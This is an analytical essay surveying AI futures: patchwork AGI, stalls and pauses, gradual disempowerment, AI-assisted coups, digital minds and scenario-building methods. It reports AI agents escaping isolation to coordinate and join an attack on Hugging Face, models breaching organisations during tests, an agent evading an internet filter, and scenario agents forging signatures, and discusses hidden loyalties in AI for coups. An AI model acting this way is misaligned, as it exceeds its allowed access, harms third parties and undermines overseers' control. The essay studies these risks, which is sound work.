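In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services, each built for a bounded task, than from a single agent. The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to networks of agents that delegate to one another or buy one another's skills, and calls the result "patchwork AGI".

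In the paper's example, a group of AI agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first combines the results. If agents can find one another through shared protocols, a large network of them might eventually handle most cognitive work. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better program for dividing up tasks, even if no individual agent has improved. People might also belong to the network, doing narrow or physical jobs while software sets the goals.

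Cost drives the process because most tasks don't need the most expensive model, so firms have a reason to use cheaper specialized ones. If agents remain awkward to deploy, the network of agents stays sparse and general ability arrives later.

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but a network of agents could behave badly even if every agent in it passes its test. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying individual agents and assuring the safety of the system. There may also be no clear moment when AGI arrives and no one clearly responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can, and keeping agent markets separate from the open internet. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on their proposal with a "governance graph" that sets out the rules agents must follow.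 Power would probably shift from the companies that train the best models to those that run the marketplaces and coordinating software.

The patchwork route can be hard to tell from the tool route. Aguirre recommends combining components that are each far from AGI into a general, capable and controllable whole. A patchwork AGI might have the same components, but nobody would control the whole.

The network may not need specialists, because single models keep acquiring new skills. Tomašev and colleagues based their case partly on the uneven abilities of 2025 models, most of which could not complete three-hour software tasks. Agents have since shown that they can coordinate without anyone planning it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test,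 and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents all came from one company's test, so the episode is better evidence for unplanned coordination than for a division of labour among specialists.

Most of the writing on this route describes mechanisms and safeguards. Anyone writing a detailed scenario would also have to decide which firms run the coordinating software, who first notices that the network has become generally capable, and what a government could switch off without stopping much of the economy.

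### Emulated brains

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which engineers scan human brains in fine detail, model how each type of cell handles signals, and run the models on computers. Owners can copy the resulting minds cheaply and run them faster than biological ones. Hanson, an economist, concludes that wages would fall close to the cost of running a mind and that the economy might double every month or so. The minds would start with human motives, so they would be less strange than other kinds of AI, but they would still have ordinary human vices. Whoever owned the first good copies would have an enormous advantage.

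The book describes consequences in great detail but covers the events that lead to them much more thinly. The route also looks remote. In 2024 scientists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring map is also still a long way from a working mind. Other kinds of AI will very likely come first, unless something stops their development for decades.

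### Large effects without superintelligence

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) responds to the call for alternatives to *AI 2027*. In it, AI becomes reliable and learns to work for long periods, but stops getting much smarter. By spring 2027, about 4 per cent of people are still smarter than the best models. AI can therefore do most office work, but AI research and other frontier fields still depend on exceptional people.

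Reported unemployment rises from 6 per cent in early 2027 to about 25 per cent by the end of 2029, as first office software and then humanoid robots replace workers. The American government sends cheques, then adopts a basic income of $1,000 a month. One company's social network generates videos and artificial friends to suit each user, and in the 2028 election it runs highly effective advertisements for one candidate but not the other. By 2035 a third of Americans are nominally employed, and most people spend their days on the network.

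In this scenario, nobody solves alignment. Agents at a law firm, for example, forge clients' signatures knowing this is illegal. But no system is clever enough to take over, so the main dangers are concentrated ownership and very good persuasion. A single blog post covers the scenario's actors, sequence of events and consequences.

The story is least convincing about where progress stops. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues suggest that human geniuses may be close to the limit of intelligence for a system the size of a brain, and that greater intelligence needs far more computing power than developers have. But a data centre can be much larger than a brain, and the story's economy is growing by 20 per cent a year by 2029. At that rate it would double in under four years, which should pay for much more computing power.

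The early evidence is mixed. *A Medium Scenario* has a model passing 50 per cent on a reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, in November 2025. A reader later noted that a different company's model had scored 45 per cent, which is close. But in the story, automating AI research is barely worthwhile even in the winter of 2027–28, whereas Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. These ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so they warrant some caution.

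Readers also doubted the ending, in which hardly anyone has children. One pointed out that a small group that kept having large families would grow exponentially.

### Seven ways progress could stop

What carries on after AI progress stops, and what could restart it, depends on the cause.

| Cause | What stops | What continues | What could restart progress | Nearest published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
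| Technical plateau | Gains in general ability | Adoption, cheaper models, gains in narrow fields | A new method | Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues |
| Financial crash | New data centres and the largest training runs | Use of existing models and chips | Profits, cheaper credit or state funding | "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations |
| Loss of chip supply | Growth in computing power | Work on installed chips, more efficient software | New factories, after several years | The Centre's ending with an invasion of Taiwan |
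| War | Trade and much civilian research | Military AI, perhaps faster than before | Peace, on the winners' terms | RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" |
| Public backlash | Visible products, permission for data centres | Secret, military and foreign work | A crisis that AI could help with, or fading anger | None that centres on it |
| Treaty | Training above agreed limits | Permitted uses, research on algorithms, cheating | Agreed safety tests, expiry or withdrawal | *AI 2040* |
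| Halt by a developer | Particular training runs, tests or releases | Existing products, rivals' work | The developer's own decision | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |

A plateau and a crash can look alike at first, because investors leave in both. In "Plateau", AI disappoints businesses, geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty make investors nervous, and private money for huge training facilities runs out. A government could restart progress by replacing that money if funding were the only problem, but the same spending would achieve little if the method had reached its limit. AI research has recovered from two long slumps, one after the first enthusiasm of the 1950s and another after the boom of the 1980s. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who wanted to open up a broader range of futures, mention these slumps in a footnote but say that their framework assumes the present boom continues.

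Some supply shocks would only slow AI down. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues estimate that a 32 per cent tariff on chips, which make up about 41 per cent of the cost of a data centre, would raise that cost by 13 per cent. By contrast, an invasion of Taiwan could cut off most advanced chips, frighten investors and prompt governments to seek military uses for the chips they already had. Removing one of these obstacles would not remove the others, so a scenario that includes only one will probably make recovery look too easy.

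Public backlash is the least developed of the seven. In *A Medium Scenario*, companies cut hiring for new office jobs by more than two-thirds, and the protests that follow win job placement programmes in a couple of states. The British "Transformation Economy" has large protests too, but AI progress continues. Anyone writing a fuller backlash scenario would need to work out who organises the opposition, what they manage to block, and how they respond when companies move abroad.

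Treaties have had fuller treatment since *AI 2040*. When Kokotajlo argued for international coordination in 2025, Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto a binding treaty. A direct deal between the United States and China would avoid that problem, but researchers might still find a far more efficient algorithm, which could make a limit on large data centres useless.

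### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two developers paused some of their AI work after security incidents involving their models. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

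OpenAI stopped again in September. The company said an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. It then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

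Much of the industry carried on. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

Earlier scenarios had come fairly close to anticipating the real pauses, especially the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, though the Centre for Future Generations had set aside breached safety thresholds as a factor. Those pauses followed accidents and were shorter and more partial than the one in *AI 2027*. Formal limits seem to have mattered less than the accidents did. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with safeguards. Scenario writers who look for a single decision to stop may therefore miss a more likely pattern, in which companies repeatedly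 pause and restart parts of their work while their rivals continue.

### A stall from late-2026 capability

Stall scenarios go out of date, as the OECD's already has. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure, about half the time. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September on the organisers' like-for-like measure. Such results are weak evidence of how useful AI is in an ordinary office, but they rule out a stall at the 2025 level. People could lose access to today's systems through war or a treaty, but that would be a retreat from the capability reached by late 2026.

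If frontier AI stopped improving now, the world would still have AI that can do days of programming and break into real organisations, as it did over the summer. Defenders would have time to repair their software, because the most capable attackers would no longer be improving. But less advanced developers would have time to catch up, so abilities that a few companies now guard could spread to almost anyone. A stall might therefore reduce the concentration of power but increase misuse. Employers would keep finding uses for the systems they already had, perhaps for a decade or more.

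*A Medium Scenario* is the closest account of such a world, but its AI keeps improving until 2027 and its robots until 2029. A long period without AGI is a serious possibility. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert imply about a 60 per cent chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2050. That figure includes both stalled progress and steady progress that falls short of the Institute's demanding definition.

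## Little-examined social, political and moral outcomes

Many stories about capable AI end with machines taking over, a world of plenty, or life going on much as before. Researchers who study AI risk have long suspected that there are other endings. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 of them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to say how it had probably happened. They ran the survey in August 2020, and 75 people replied. It offered five scenarios:

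- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence;
- AI makes a war between humans far worse;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed considerably despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

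People who judged why a car wouldn't start mostly failed to notice that causes were missing from the list. But these researchers gave unlisted futures a weight of 20 per cent, more than any of the five listed ones. That figure probably overstates how much they expected something new, because some of their "other" answers were variations on the five. Most of the other scenarios they described, though, had no public write-up at the time.

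The survey is no longer current. It asked only about catastrophes, so it could not show how likely researchers thought good outcomes were, or strange but harmless ones.

### Losing influence without a revolt

The survey's third scenario is an early version of what is now the best-known alternative to a sudden takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasted "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up until society passes a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) then argued that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to seize power.

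Their argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control, but they get much of their influence from being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could end this:

1. Firms replace workers and managers with AI because their competitors do. Labour's share of American output, which has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, falls towards zero.
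2. People earn less, so their spending guides less of what the economy produces. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent of American output.
3. Governments tax AI profits instead of wages and have less reason to keep citizens educated, productive and content. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens.
4. AI takes over policing and defence. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and rulers have always had to allow for that.
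5. AI produces most news, entertainment and companionship. Ideas that ruin their followers used to die out with them, but AI could keep spreading such ideas anyway.

In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food. Early prosperity would not rule out either outcome, because wages in the simplified model rise for a while before collapsing.

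Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check moves the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people who once supported the state through their taxes would depend on it for their living. They would need the state to keep serving their interests at the same time as it lost its reasons to do so.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes the best objection to the idea that humanity as a whole would gradually lose control. He argues that when human wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them might push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, because they are easy to copy, or governments could tax away more than half of it. A few people would then own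 almost everything, but humans would still be in control. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI does what its developers want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that a title can outlast the power behind it. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how it spends them. But English kings knew they were losing power, and one was executed and another deposed in the process. The example shows that formal authority can become empty, but it is weak evidence that powerful people would let this happen quietly. Davidson's objection seems largely right about presidents and chief executives, but it gives other people little reassurance.

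Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. He also objects that society in these accounts slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and discuss how AI policing could weaken protest. But resistance rarely succeeds in their account, and a scenario writer could easily add a strike that works or an election that reverses a policy.

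Jedlička also argues that the expectation of AGI could disrupt society before AGI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues describe one such effect, in which people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers run short of skilled staff and have more reason to use AI.

Gradual disempowerment is no longer a neglected topic. The machine learning conference ICML published the argument in 2025 as *Position*, and others have since tried to define, model and measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate category, even when people remain numerous and prosperous. To fall into this category, people must have lost influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as an accumulation of local decisions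 to delegate, many of them rational.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index is

*Dis*ₜ = *V*(alone) − E[*V*ₜ(advised)],

where *V*(alone) is the value the person could have secured without the adviser, and E[*V*ₜ(advised)] is the expected value of carrying on with the adviser from time *t*. The model judges both by the person's original goals. A positive index means the person would have done better alone. The model covers people who still want the same things but have become less able to get them. It leaves out advice that changes what they want, which is probably the harder case to notice.

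Measurement is at an earlier stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real use of language models, such as a user who comes away with a distorted picture of reality, but does not count deference to an AI system alone. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, which on its own would halve it in a little over eight years. It bases this rate partly on a study of monthly skill loss among individuals, so the rate is little more than a guess. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

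People have now written far more theory than stories about this idea. Davidson complains that the original paper never explains concretely how a small ruling group would lose its power, which a detailed scenario would have to do.

### A small group with loyal machines

Davidson worries more about people who use AI to seize power deliberately. A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom can refuse or expose the plot. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot of 1,000 people has almost no chance of staying secret, and a plot of 100 has a 37 per cent chance. A plot of ten people with many obedient machines has a 90 per cent chance.

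Research on AI-assisted coups describes three main ways one could happen, none of which requires an AI system with ambitions of its own. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a company or agency could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

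The plot works only if the AI reliably hands power to the plotters. Developers who can build such a system could also train it to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training can remove that refusal or leave it out. The safeguard therefore depends on who can inspect the training and the system's instructions, and on whether they would report what they found.

The outcome could be even worse if the AI is less reliable than the plotters think. They can't ask many people to check it without revealing the plot, so they might miss the problem and seize a country on the AI's behalf.

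*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence with a number from 0 to 1, but leaves open how people share that influence. A future in which fifty people permanently ruled everyone else would be hard to classify, because humanity would in one sense still be in charge, but most people would think it had lost a great deal.

The 2020 survey would probably have counted such a seizure as misuse, along with every other deliberate abuse of AI. Researchers have since analysed it separately and in some detail. A good scenario would add the people and governments around the plot, such as a contractor who notices an odd instruction, a judge whose ruling nobody enforces, and an allied government that has to decide whom to recognise.

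### AI systems as moral patients and political actors

The scenarios listed in the 2020 survey were about what AI might do to people, but other futures involve obligations that people might have to AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Such a system could be a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake.

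In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked only about minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median answers were:

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one eventually | 73% |
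| One exists by 2030 | 20% |
| One exists by 2040 | 40% |
| One exists by 2050 | 50% |
| One exists by 2100 | 65% |

Participants then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates suggest that, within five years of its creation, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. They expected many of these minds to ask for legal protection or rights, and the public to disagree sharply about whether the minds were conscious. They thought that within a decade basic protection from harm might win moderate support, but full civil rights would not.

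The survey's obvious weakness is its sample, because people who agree to spend time answering questions about digital minds are more likely than most to take the idea seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. They cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the American public also gave a median date of 2050 for AI with subjective experience. That agreement makes the dates seem less eccentric, although the respondents to both surveys could be wrong. Sceptics also argue that the subject distracts from more tangible harms, and that concern for machines could help the people responsible for those harms avoid accountability.

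Many of the political consequences don't depend on whether AI systems feel anything. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) therefore counts systems that look like candidates for moral concern. Shiller scores each one from 1 to 3 on five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, ability to deal with an open-ended environment, ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He then squares the total and divides by 225 to get the system's degree of "mindedness", so a total of 10 gives 44 per cent. A system with the lowest score on every trait still gets 11 per cent, which seems too high.

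Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his range spans several orders of magnitude. In his median case, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. People would become attached to them long before philosophers reached any agreement about them. Users could then demand that a company not delete a companion, courts would have to decide who could sue on its behalf, and political parties could take sides. If the law also gave each system a vote, a company could create a million voters by making a million copies.

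People could mistreat digital minds that suffer, or they could give money, power and protection to software that feels nothing. Participants in the 2025 survey disagreed on whether caring for digital minds would help or hinder AI safety. Tools that reveal how a model works could help with both care and safety, but monitoring and shutdown might harm a digital mind while keeping people safe.

Researchers have now run surveys about digital minds and estimated how many there could be, and philosophers write about them regularly. Governments have paid them far less attention. When Caviola and Saad wrote their report, they knew of no government with a plan for digital minds, and of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged the possibility of such minds.

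### Orders that neither Washington nor Beijing leads

Participants in the same survey expected the United States and China to produce most of the first digital minds. RAND's eight worlds also focus on how AGI affects the United States and its adversaries. But countries that don't build the best models could still set the terms on which people use AI, if they control something the leading countries need.

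Some countries other than the United States and China already have leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. The European Union has a large market and an AI law, and the Gulf states have energy and money. These countries could agree to guarantee one another's supplies and to admit only AI systems that met common rules. If open models were good enough for most uses, these countries could do without the best American or Chinese systems, and the companies that made those systems might accept the rules to keep their customers.

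The best objection is that this coalition would be easy to break. Washington has already pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. A country that relies on American troops will hesitate to deny American companies a market. The members would also have different interests, and Taiwan could not take part on the same terms as France. These are good reasons to doubt that such an order would emerge by 2030, but weaker reasons to leave it out of scenarios that run to 2050.

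There may also be no leader. Davidson briefly imagines about twenty leading AI companies, with separate AI systems in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. Agreements would be harder to keep in that world. If each bloc independently has a 90 per cent chance of honouring a pause, the chance that all of them honour it is 81 per cent with two blocs but only 66 per cent with four. However, no single government or company could decide everybody's future, and a country refused by one supplier could turn to another.

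Jedlička adds that political systems will probably adopt AI at different speeds. That would let people compare the results and perhaps change course. Of the outcomes in this section, orders led by third countries seem to have received the least detailed study, at least in English.

### Good outcomes beyond survival

Humanity could avoid disaster and still end up in a very wide range of futures. Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* sorts the ways humanity could survive AI into those where AI never becomes extremely powerful and those where it does but doesn't destroy humanity. This classification is useful for studying extinction, but survival is a low standard for a good future. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, compare the surviving people in one of their worst cases to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they can neither understand nor influence.

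Writers who ask what a good future would contain have given several answers, and a future could combine some of them:

- AI makes everyone so rich, and bargaining so easy, that cooperation pays better than conflict.
- Communities live by different values, and anyone can leave one for another.
- Humanity puts off permanent choices until it understands its values better, an intermediate state that some writers call "viatopia".
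- People and advanced AI systems agree on a lasting division of resources.
- AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and helps to bring it about.

The first answer depends on how much people value extra wealth. Suppose two powers each hold half of a world output of 100 units, and a war would give each an even chance of holding everything or being left with one unit. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, peace is better than war by about 2.3 doublings. After tenfold growth the advantage rises to about 4.0, so abundance does make war less attractive for them. But a power that values every unit equally slightly prefers war however rich the world becomes, because war gives it an average of 50.5 units compared with 50 in peace, and 500.5 compared with 500 after tenfold growth. Growth also doesn't make rank less scarce, because only one country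 can be the most powerful.

The right to leave requires someone to stop powerful communities from closing their borders. That enforcer would need power over every community, so nobody could move out of its reach. Ordinary states already hold such power within their borders, but people can at least move from one state to another.

All of these visions say much more about the final outcome than about the transition to it. The best time for someone to seize a lasting advantage would be during that transition, when AI is becoming powerful and the new institutions are still incomplete. A supporter can reasonably answer that it is hard to plan a transition without some idea of where it should end, and that postponing permanent choices at least limits the damage from a wrong one. But postponement also requires people with the power to prevent anyone from choosing early, and they might not want to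 give that power up. Writers have described and compared the good outcomes fairly well, but accounts of how to reach any of them, with named actors and believable steps, still need much more work.

### Two outcomes at once

Gradual loss of influence and widespread belief in AI consciousness usually appear in separate scenarios, but each could greatly change the other. The sequence below is an original illustration, not a forecast.

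The scenario begins in the early 2030s, when office work is disappearing and tens of millions of people talk every day to an AI companion that remembers them. A company announces that it will retire an old model. Users protest, and some sincerely believe the company is about to kill a friend. Legislators who want to calm the dispute can choose between two kinds of law.

The first kind of law protects AI systems from harm. It bars companies from deleting certain systems, copying them without limit or running them without breaks. This makes AI more expensive, so some people keep their jobs for longer and human economic influence declines more slowly. Trade unions might support the law just to protect jobs, even if few of their members believe that the machines can feel. The law also makes it harder to monitor or shut down a system that misbehaves, which raises the risk of losing control in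 an emergency.

The second kind lets AI systems earn and own property. Davidson found that the economic argument for gradual disempowerment lacked a reason why AI would come to hold wealth of its own, and these scenarios supply one. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of all wealth, and all wealth earns 20 per cent a year. People spend three-quarters of their returns, so their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, while the AI systems reinvest everything and their wealth grows by 20 per cent. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 34 years. Taxing half of the AI systems' returns would delay this to about 99 years, and taxing three-quarters would prevent it, leaving aside what people did with the revenue. Voters who believed that the AI systems had earned their money might reject either tax as theft.

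Automation could in turn affect what people believe about AI consciousness. People without work would have more time for AI companions, and AI would write more of what they read about consciousness. The companies that train the companions could make them plead for rights or deny having feelings, whichever suited the business, so public belief would be poor evidence of what the machines experience. Other people would react against all this. Someone who lost a job to AI, for example, might be insulted by the idea that it suffers. Jedlička expects both attachment to AI and resistance to it to change the course of events.

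The timing of the dispute matters as much as the choice of law. If it comes while most people still work and pay taxes, they can strike, vote and bargain over the terms, and a bad law can still be repealed. If it comes twenty years later, a government funded by AI profits may grant or refuse rights with little regard for what either side believes. By then, those who gained property under a new property law could be among the strongest opponents of repealing it.

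## Building scenarios from many dimensions at once

A writer can work out by hand how two outcomes would affect each other, but not every way a dozen factors could combine. In two techniques, people judge only how the factors fit together in pairs, and a computer applies those judgements to every combination. Morphological analysis removes combinations that contradict themselves, while cross-impact balance keeps those whose parts support one another.

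### Morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the late 1940s and applied it to subjects as different as aircraft engines and space law. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, give examples from some 80 later articles, on topics that range from engineering design to creative writing. The procedure has four steps:

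1. List the dimensions of the problem and the values each can take.
2. Compare every value of each dimension with every value of the others, and mark the pairs that cannot occur together.
3. Delete every combination that contains a forbidden pair.
4. Explore the rest by fixing one or two values and seeing what remains possible elsewhere.

If dimension *i* has *vᵢ* values and there are *N* dimensions, the number of combinations is the product

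*v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ,

with *n* = *N*. The number of pairs to judge is the sum of the pairwise products,

*v*₁*v*₂ + *v*₁*v*₃ + … + *v*ₙ₋₁*v*ₙ.

The first number grows far faster than the second:

| Dimensions | Values each | Pairs to judge | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 4 | 576 | 262,144 |

With nine dimensions of four values each, a group can cover about a quarter of a million futures by judging 576 pairs of values, which takes a few days. Judging pairs saves no work when there are only two dimensions, because each pair is already a complete combination.

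*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) distinguishes three grounds for those judgements. Some pairs are contradictory by definition. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, a policy of building only in the largest cities contradicted one of giving everybody the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with what we know about the world, as a plan to prevent earthquakes would. A third kind is possible but unwelcome. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out giving specialised equipment to rescue services that had not trained their staff to use it. Ritchey wants groups to label these value judgements so that nobody mistakes them for facts. The Centre for Future Generations' exclusion of a future with open models and no large-scale misuse would need such a label, because the Centre did not think that future unlikely.

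Ritchey also warns beginners against ruling out too many combinations. Suppose a team forbids the pair "fast AI progress" and "contented public" because fast progress would destroy jobs. If job loss is already a dimension, the team has counted its effect twice and removed every future in which AI advances quickly, people keep their jobs and the public is contented. Ritchey recommends asking whether one dimension in each pair directly limits the other, and allowing all their combinations if the effect runs through a third dimension.

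According to Ritchey, most studies keep between 1 and 10 per cent of the combinations, though studies of the distant future tend to keep more because so little can be ruled out. The first British exercise and the Centre for Future Generations each kept about 41 per cent, which fits that pattern. *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey's 2022 overview, advises groups to stay open to combinations that look "just plain weird" at first, since some of them are new ideas.

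Checking values in pairs misses contradictions that only appear when three values are combined. For example, a future with powerful open models, poor defences and little misuse is hard to believe, but each pair of those values is possible. Powerful open models can exist with little misuse if defences are good, poor defences can exist with little misuse if the models are weak, and powerful open models can exist with poor defences. A computer that checks only pairs will therefore keep this future, and a person has to catch such cases when reading the scenarios that remain.

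### Kilian's fourteen dimensions

Kyle Kilian, then a graduate student, used morphological analysis in one of the most ambitious attempts to map AI futures. In an early call for survey participants, he described 13 dimensions and 43 conditions, his word for values. Each dimension has three or four conditions, so four dimensions must have four and nine must have three. That gives 4⁴ × 3⁹ = 5,038,848 combinations and 852 pairs of conditions from different dimensions.

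The published study, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), is larger, with 14 dimensions and a reported 15,116,544 combinations. It reports 47 conditions, but its table lists 46, the number that produces that total (4⁴ × 3¹⁰). These 46 conditions form 981 pairs in which the two conditions come from different dimensions.

Six of the dimensions describe the technology, including how capable AI becomes, how fast the change is and how widely AI spreads. Three cover competition and risk. The other five concern control, including who develops advanced AI, in which region, and how strong international governance is.

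Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate each condition separately for how likely it was and how much impact it would have on society and security. They recruited at universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence bodies, and online forums. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the extremes were:

| | Highest average ratings | Lowest average ratings |
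|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The US or Europe gets there first (0.78); AI failures are the main risk (0.74); goal alignment stays unsolved (0.74) | AI barely improves (0.27); Africa or Latin America gets there first (0.27); a lone individual does (0.31) |
| Impact | Fast takeoff (0.88); arms race (0.86); AI that seeks power (0.84) | Strong safety standards among companies (0.12); cooperation (0.13); development by a coalition of states (0.15) |

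A high impact rating evidently means harm, since cooperation scored so low. The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, because the ratings for the three periods in which advanced AI might arrive add up to 1.51: 0.42 for within 20 years, 0.66 for 20 to 40 years, and 0.43 for later.

In one departure from the usual story, respondents rated the likelihood of an "AI ecology", in which many interacting systems become highly capable together, at 0.66, against 0.51 for a single human-level AGI. They rated a fast takeoff at 0.45 and development confined to one laboratory or government programme at 0.38. Kilian and colleagues conclude that belief in a sudden breakthrough by one group was declining, though they collected these answers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

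The next step, in which Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging its two ratings, is less convincing. AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, moderately fast takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. But a pair can't be more likely than its less likely member. Averaging also hides contradictions. "AI barely improves" and "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within days, can't both be true, yet they would average 0.36. A consistency check should remove that pair, but the example Kilian and colleagues give of a removed pair is a condition matched with itself. They also say that 1,120 pairs remained after the check, but there are only 981 possible pairs across different dimensions, so their list seems to contain repeats.

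They then sorted the pairs with k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups with similar values. They used four groups and built a future from each:

| Future | Capability | Pace and date of advanced AI | Who has it | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Low | Slow, after 2062 | Almost anyone | Countries turn inward |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate | Fairly fast, 2042–2062 | Leading companies in several countries | A few companies dominate |
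| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Spread across many systems | Unexpected, 2042–2062 | Leading companies in several countries | A few companies dominate |
| Emergence | AGI | Very fast, before 2042 | One company or government | Arms race |

From the first row to the last, AI arrives sooner and faster, and fewer actors control it, so the fourteen dimensions have again produced something close to a single scale. The clustering probably caused this, because it groups conditions with similar *scores*, whether or not they fit together in the same world. It puts high-impact conditions in one future and low-impact conditions in another.

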